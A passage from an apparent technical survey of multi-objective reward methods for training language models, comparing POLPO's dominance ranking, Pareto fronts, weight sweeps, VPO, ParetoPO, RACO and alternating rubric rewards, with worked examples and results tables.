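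On IFM5, POLPO scored 4.2 points higher than training on the pass rate, well beyond the spread between runs. It beat DPO-Pareto by only 0.3 points, which is within that spread, and DPO-Pareto did better on prompts with one or four constraints. This simpler method therefore achieved almost all of the gain on this dataset, although it did badly on programs. GDPO, which normalises each constraint separately, scored 56.8%, about the same as training on the pass rate. On MulDimIF, POLPO's one-point lead over training on the pass rate could be due to chance.

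MathIF has 420 questions, so POLPO's lead there is eight questions over DPO-Pareto and 13 over the pass rate. When the model answered without reasoning first, POLPO led the all-pass reward by five questions, 21.4% to 20.2%. The all-pass model gave more correct answers, 31.4% to 26.9%, but the POLPO model met all the instructions more often, 81.4% to 55.7%. Someone who mainly wants correct answers would choose the all-pass model. Dominance treats correctness as one check among several, so it doesn't rank a correct answer with a formatting mistake above a well-formatted wrong one.

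### Separating the order from the likelihood

POLPO differs from GRPO in how it ranks responses and in its loss. Yamashita and colleagues varied the two separately on MBPP. To combine dominance with GRPO, they used POLPO's initial pushes, such as +0.25 for A and −0.75 for C, as GRPO's advantages. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Ranking | 0.6B model, GRPO | 0.6B model, likelihood | 4B model, GRPO | 4B model, likelihood |
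|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full passes above the rest | 41.5 | 39.9 | 66.5 | 66.4 |
| Pass rate | 42.5 | 42.0 | 66.6 | 67.4 |
| Dominance | 40.5 | 44.7 | 66.2 | 67.9 |

Yamashita and colleagues conclude that the improvement seems to need both dominance and the likelihood, since neither dominance with GRPO nor the likelihood with another ranking beat ordinary GRPO on the smaller model. But POLPO and POLPO-Rate used higher learning rates than GRPO, 2.5 times as high for the smaller model and five times as high for the larger one. POLPO-All and dominance with GRPO used GRPO's lower rates, so they may simply have learned more slowly.

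POLPO and POLPO-Rate had the same settings, so comparing them is the fairest test of dominance. POLPO led by 2.7 points on the smaller model and 0.5 on the larger, but POLPO-Rate's own scores varied between runs with standard deviations of 1.9 and 2.1. Each problem also had only three tests, so at most about 7% of the smaller model's groups and 2% of the larger model's contained both dominance and responses with incomparable results. In nearly all the other groups, dominance and the pass rate rank the responses identically. Dominance may have helped on MBPP, but these runs aren't enough to establish that.

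There was no such test on written instructions, so POLPO's lead on IFM5 could come from the ranking or from the DPO-style loss. The loss seems more likely. Before training, dominance left different results unranked in 9% of the IFM5 groups and 31% of the MulDimIF groups. If dominance explained most of the improvement, POLPO's lead should have been larger on MulDimIF, but it was larger on IFM5. This argument is only suggestive because MulDimIF scores were already close to 90% under every method, which left less room for improvement.

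No other group appears to have published a replication of POLPO yet. The nearest independent evidence is the tool-calling experiment by Xu, Chen and colleagues, in which ranking filtered responses by dominance did better than ranking them by total reward. When they used dominance to adjust the advantages instead of adding a pairwise loss, the model answered 63.8% of the questions correctly, about halfway between the results for the filter alone and the pairwise loss. Dominance may therefore be useful without a likelihood, though these gaps are only seven or eight questions from single runs. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* similarly trains agents to balance accuracy against efficiency, first with adjustable weights and then with advantages calculated from each response's place in the dominance ranking.

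### Groups without dominance and checks that err

If no response in a group dominates another, POLPO's loss is zero and the group provides no training signal. POLPO has a signal whenever the all-pass reward does, because a response that passes every constraint dominates any response that fails one, but it never has a signal when the pass rate has none. At the start of training, POLPO had a signal in nearly as many groups as the pass rate did. On MathIF, 75.2% of the starting model's groups contained a response that dominated another, 0.3 points below the share containing responses with different pass rates. On IFM5 and MulDimIF, the two shares were equal.

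These prompts had at most eight constraints. Dominance is much rarer on longer lists of independent constraints. With 20, each met half the time, most groups of eight responses would have no effect on training, while the pass rate would still rank some of their responses. Dominance was still common on FizzBuzz, which had 60 checks, because a single branch determines the result of many of them. The signal can also weaken as the policy improves. Among AceCode groups in which at least one response still failed a test, the share with a dominance pair fell from about 74% to 62% during training.

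Wrong verdicts can create or hide dominance. Suppose two responses are equally good on all ten of their constraints, and each check independently errs 5% of the time. One response will then appear to dominate the other in 49% of cases. Comparing pass rates doesn't avoid this problem, since it would rank one response above the other in 54% of cases. Errors that always favour the same kind of response do more harm than random ones.

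Unit tests are especially prone to this kind of error because a faulty program can pass every test written for it. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (An, 2026) proposes a method for checks whose failures are reliable but whose passes show only that no fault was found. The method makes failed responses less likely and treats the others as unlabelled instead of rewarding them. It increased the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct with unit tests, constraint checks and a model's checks of its own work. POLPO, by contrast, relies on passes as well as failures. A ranks above C only because A passed the language check, so if that pass was a mistake, the two summaries are tied and the ranking is wrong.

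## Keeping the reward as a vector

POLPO, from Yamashita and colleagues, compares whole satisfaction vectors but produces a single policy with a fixed balance between the constraints. A designer can instead keep a separate reward for each constraint, train a range of policies or one adjustable policy, and choose the balance later. Reinforcement-learning researchers disagree about whether this is ever necessary.

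### Whether one number is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities arise because they help an agent maximise reward in a complex environment. One of their examples is an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help.

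*Reward is enough* defines reward as a single number at each step. It argues that multiple objectives need no special treatment, because "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". It also argues that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward would solve the special cases too, while methods for special cases usually don't generalise. Richard Sutton, a co-author, had put it more strongly in 2015: "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Some of his critics report the remark in an online post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

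Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted sums cannot reach every trade-off and that no scalar can represent a strict priority order. They answer the argument about generality by noting that a scalar is a vector with one component, which makes the vector the general case. They also point to animals, which must respond to pain at once but can put off hunger for hours or days. And if an agent learns about each component separately, it can adapt almost immediately when its goals change, which it cannot do if it has seen only the total.

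The two papers partly address different questions. The pebble example suggests that almost any reward could produce intelligence, but it doesn't suggest that a designer can find a reward that expresses what a user wants. Silver and colleagues themselves distinguish their claim from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about expressing goals.

Later work has answered much of the question about goals. Skalse and Abate's theorems support Vamplew and colleagues' position on most non-linear goals over average returns, but the reward for a finished response can still be any function of its satisfaction vector.

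The argument about changing goals holds either way. If we log satisfaction vectors instead of only pass rates, we can later rescore the log for a user who cares mainly about the source.

### What a vector-valued learner produces

If each policy has a vector of average results, maximisation no longer identifies a single best policy, so the learner looks for the Pareto front, the set of undominated policies.

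The simplest way to approximate the frontier is to train one policy for each of many weightings, but the number of training runs grows quickly with the number of constraints. With weights in steps of 0.1, three constraints require 66 runs and eight require 19,448. To reduce the amount of training, a baseline in *SURF* (2026) trains only the policies at the two ends of the frontier and interpolates between their parameters.

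A weight-conditioned policy takes the weights as part of its input, so one model can serve users with different priorities. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) found that one such policy, with the weights in its prompt, reached a frontier comparable to that of separately trained policies.

Comparing two frontiers requires another judgement, the choice of a reference point. The usual measure is hypervolume, the size of the region that a frontier dominates, measured from that point. Suppose one method finds policies with results (3, 1) and (1, 3), and another finds only (2, 2). Measured from (0, 0), the first frontier covers an area of 5 and the second an area of 4. Measured from (1, 1), the first covers an area of 0 and the second an area of 1, so the ranking reverses.

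Keeping the reward as a vector postpones aggregation but doesn't remove it. Someone must still pick a policy from the frontier, supply weights to the adjustable policy, or set minimum rates, as in MOPO.

### What a sweep of weights can miss

Suppose three policies have returns of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another. If the first objective has weight w and the second 1 − w, the policies score w, 1 − w and 0.4. At least one of the first two scores 0.5 or more, so the third is not the best under any weighting.

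Choosing between the first two policies by coin toss gives an average reward of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the third policy's (0.4, 0.4). But no single run of this mixture achieves both objectives. The mixture makes the third policy redundant if the utility applies to the averages, but may not if it applies to each run.

| Criterion | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.4) | Coin toss between the first two |
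|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average of each run's smaller return | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Smaller of the two average returns | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The third policy lies in a dent in the frontier, below the straight line that joins the other two. A policy is called supported if it is best under some weighting, which is never true of a policy in a dent. If the third policy earned (0.6, 0.6) instead, it would lie above the line and be best for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

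Mixing policies fills in the dents in the Pareto front, but trying a range of weights may still not find the mixtures. At w = 0.5, every mixture of the first two policies gets the same score, and at any other weight, one of the two policies scores higher than any mixture. A fixed penalty had the same problem with limits on average cost.

Language-model training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which breaks such ties. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(weighted reward/β), where β is the penalty's strength. Suppose the three returns belong to three responses that are equally likely at the start, and β is 0.05, as in *SURF*'s language-model test. With w at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, each policy gives the same response, one of the first two, at least 96% of the time. Only weights close to 0.5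 produce a real mixture. *SURF* therefore adjusts the four middle weights during the search to space the results more evenly along the frontier.

Other papers report the same problem with weighted sums. *CRAFT* (2026), which searches for prompts that are both short and accurate, found that a weighted sum fixed in advance often recovered only a narrow part of the frontier. In *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025), weighted sums often drove the policy towards the ends of the frontier, and training became unstable or collapsed.

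That paper did better with Tchebycheff scalarisation. This rule measures how far each objective's score falls short of an ideal value, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. If the ideal is (1, 1) and the weights are equal, the rule chooses (0.4, 0.4) over (1, 0) and (0, 1), because its largest shortfall is 0.6 and theirs is 1. The rule can select points in dents in the Pareto front, but it still reduces the vector to one number.

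### Learning the vector from comparisons

These methods assume that someone has already listed the objectives and can score them. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) try to infer a vector reward from an expert's comparisons. The expert sees two runs and can prefer either one, call them equally good or call them incomparable. Ordinary preference learning usually discards the "incomparable" answers.

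Let δ be the difference between the two runs' reward vectors. Their model scores the four possible answers as follows:

- first run better: half the sum of δ's entries
- second run better: minus that amount
- equally good: a constant α
- incomparable: β + γ × spread, where the spread is the length of δ after subtracting the average entry from each one.

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. With two objectives, α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, a difference of (3, 3) makes "first run better" 88% likely, and a difference of (3, −3) makes "incomparable" 95% likely.

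Drago and colleagues require γ to be large enough that two runs count as incomparable when one is much better on every objective but one, and much worse on that one. With four or more objectives, two runs will then most likely also count as incomparable when one is far better on a single objective and level on the rest, even though it dominates the other. This would matter for pass-or-fail constraints, because responses often tie on most of them. The researchers also prove that no model meeting their conditions has a convex loss when there are several objectives, so training can settle on a poor solution.

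### Training varied responses for later search

A frontier can be useful even when the final weights are known. Many systems generate a pool of responses and select the best one, and a varied pool gives them more to choose from. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to produce such a pool.

Their method, VPO, has the model write three answers to a prompt one after another, so that it can take the earlier ones into account. It then draws random weightings, with every weighting equally likely, and records the best answer's score under each. The average of these scores is the reward for the whole set:

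R(S) = E_w[max over y in S of w·r(y)].

Suppose a set contains two of the original summaries. A and C together earn 0.67, the same as A alone, because C never beats A. A and B together earn 0.75, because B beats A whenever the source has more than half the weight. The pass rate gives B and C equal rewards, whereas VPO rewards the model for adding B. If the set already contains D, the reward is 1 and adding B or C doesn't increase it.

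The next table compares VPO with GRPO and with a method that trains on a fixed weighted sum but rewards the best of several samples. Each score is the best weighted sum among 3 or 30 answers, using the fixed weights from GRPO's training.

| Task | GRPO, 3 | Best-of-several, 3 | VPO, 3 | GRPO, 30 | Best-of-several, 30 | VPO, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions over several passages | 0.711 | 0.757 | 0.742 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
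| Maze with competing goals | 0.432 | 0.526 | 0.512 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.593 |
| Five-step reasoning chains | 0.212 | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
| Tool calls | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.897 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

With 30 answers, VPO clearly beat GRPO, even though GRPO trained on the same sum that the test measured. VPO's lead over best-of-several training was smaller, and with only three answers it trailed that method on three of the four tasks. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training for a pool of answers, whether or not the reward is a vector. In the maze, the untrained model scored 0.714 with 30 answers, higher than any trained model, because its answers were still varied.

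On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, GRPO did better with one attempt and VPO did better with larger pools. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search on 32 problems that neither model had solved in 30 attempts. The VPO model solved some that the GRPO model never did.

A weight-conditioned policy, also tested in the maze, ignored the weights and scored 0.205, less than half of GRPO's score. The low score means the run also failed as ordinary training, so it is weak evidence against weight-conditioning, which worked in *Which Preferences to Train On?*.

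VPO misses the same kind of answer as a sweep of weights. An answer worth (0.4, 0.4) adds no value to a set that contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), so VPO does not favor keeping it.

### Dominance ranks with weights inside them

ParetoPO, the method in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, trains agents to answer correctly with few tool calls. Its efficiency reward falls as the number of calls moves away from the fewest that any successful run has used for that question.

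In its first stage, ParetoPO multiplies a weighted sum of the two rewards by a factor that grows when new results enlarge the frontier's hypervolume. In its second stage, it sorts each group of runs into ranks. Runs that no other run dominates form rank 1, runs dominated only by rank 1 runs form rank 2, and so on. Runs in better ranks get higher advantages, and the weighted sum adjusts the advantages within each rank.

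This method puts D in rank 1, A and B in rank 2, and C in rank 3 among the four summaries. B comes out above C because A dominates C, even though B and C are incomparable. With equal weights, A comes out above B, so the method turns the partial order into a complete one.

It also treats a wrong answer that used few calls and a right answer that used too many as incomparable. Both can be in rank 1, in which case only the weights favour the right one.

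With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ParetoPO solved 80.0% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, using 0.9 tool calls on average. Training for accuracy alone gave 77.8% with 2.1 calls. Replacing the dominance ranks with ordinary GRPO advantages lowered ParetoPO's accuracy to 77.0%, and replacing the changing weights with fixed ones lowered it to 79.1%.

The designer's choice of weights mattered much more, and it still had to be made well even with dominance ranks. Weights of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on efficiency gave a score of 80.0%, while weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gave 71.5% with 0.6 calls.

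### Correcting conflicting gradients

Other methods keep the objectives separate until the update. Each objective has its own loss and its own gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that raises that loss fastest. The best-known such method, MGDA, searches for a step that reduces every loss and stops when none exists, which can leave the model at a balance between objectives that nobody wanted. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) adapts this approach to DPO.

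*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the user's weights instead. Its method, RACO, calculates a DPO gradient for each objective, takes the weighted sum and adds a correction that favours objectives the sum would harm.

Suppose the gradients of a summary's quality and conciseness losses are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted gradient is (0.6, 0.2). A small step against it reduces the quality loss at a rate of 0.6 but raises the conciseness loss at a rate of 0.4. A correction half as long as the weighted gradient points along the conciseness gradient and changes the total to about (0.38, 0.42). A step against this new total reduces the quality loss at a rate of about 0.38 and the conciseness loss at a rate of about 0.05.

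RACO also caps each objective's share of the correction at its weight. If the correction were 40% quality and 60% conciseness, the cap would cut conciseness to its weight of 20%, and quality would make up two thirds of the mixture after rescaling.

The correction can't resolve a conflict within a single pair, so RACO can gain only by combining different pairs. In one experiment, the better summary was also the longer one in 60% of the 92,858 pairs. For these pairs, the DPO gradients for quality and brevity point in exactly opposite directions. The weighted loss on such a pair is lowest when the model's implied preference for the better summary equals the weight on quality (for example, 80%).

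Chen and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, any point their method converges to is a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, meaning the loss has zero gradient there. The correction changes the path training takes and may change which critical point it reaches, but the objective is still the weighted sum.

In the summary experiments, RACO improved quality and conciseness together, while two baselines mostly improved whichever had the larger weight. The safety experiments compared RACO with two baselines on four models, using a judge that put harmlessness first. With equal weights, RACO won 47–71% of comparisons, and three of the eight win rates were below 50%. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, it won 53–77%.

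### One group of criteria at a time

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sort the criteria for medical answers into five classes: accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. Each pass through the training data rewards only one class, using a weighted average of its criteria.

They trained four models on 4,000 HealthBench prompts and tested them on another 1,000, averaging the results over five runs.

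| Model size (parameters) | Weighted average of all criteria | Alternating classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Lan and colleagues attribute the gain partly to higher reward variance. Averaging evens out differences between responses, and the variance within a group was 0.10 for the combined reward, compared with 0.16–0.20 for single classes. But GRPO's normalisation removes such differences in scale, although a larger spread could still help by making real differences between responses easier to distinguish from the judge's errors.

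A change of weights could also explain some of the gain. Over many passes, alternation trains on the five classes for roughly equal time, while the weighted average gives more weight to classes with more or heavier criteria. An equal-weight average of the five class scores would test this explanation.

The order of the classes also matters. Before each pass, a search can try all five classes on part of the data and continue with the best. Trying them on 20% of the data raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 0.712 to 0.738, but the five trials together took as much computation as the pass itself. The search chose each class three times in 15 passes, so only the order had changed.

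### How well tuned sums do

Earlier research on training one network for several tasks gives reason to doubt complicated alternatives to a sum. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared specialised optimisers, including MGDA, with adding the tasks' losses. When every method had standard safeguards against overfitting and instability, none of the specialised optimisers consistently beat the sum in image recognition or reinforcement learning.

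They suggest that the specialised methods had looked better because they limit overfitting, which other techniques can do with less computation. Most of the specialised methods also need a separate gradient for each task, so their overhead grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while a sum needs only one gradient.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues ran large experiments on language and vision and similarly found that the special methods gave no improvement beyond what ordinary training on a weighted average could achieve. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several more studies with such results and identifies the main remaining difficulty as finding good weights, since this usually takes many training runs.

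These studies trained networks on separate tasks, such as recognising different features of a face, and one network can often do well on all of them. Constraints on a single response can conflict more directly. The recent language-model experiments are narrower, but some of their results are similar. ParetoPO's score fell by less than a point when it used well-chosen fixed weights. When Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues gave GRPO three times as many samples on questions over several passages, its best-of-three score rose from 0.741 to 0.763, closing more than half the gap to VPO's 0.779.

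### When the extra cost pays

Keeping the reward as a vector is hardest when there are many constraints, because separate gradients or policies multiply the computation and the results are harder to compare. With eight pass-or-fail constraints, there can be up to 70 satisfaction vectors where none dominates another, so a designer may have to choose among many options with no clear best one.

If one response can meet every constraint, the frontier for that prompt shrinks to a single point. A vector reward can still help training reach that point, for example by keeping partial successes like B in the pool, but the user has no trade-offs to choose between. A vector reward also helps little when the objectives nearly always agree. On UltraFeedback, where five reward scores rose and fell almost together, VPO did no better than training on a single number.

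The case for a vector is stronger when constraints conflict and users disagree about which matter more. In the earlier example, where naming the source breaks the language check, a fixed reward trains the model to give everyone the same summary. A weight-conditioned policy could give summary A, which is in French, to a reader who needs French, and summary E, which names its source, to a researcher who needs the reference, if each can say which constraint matters more to them.
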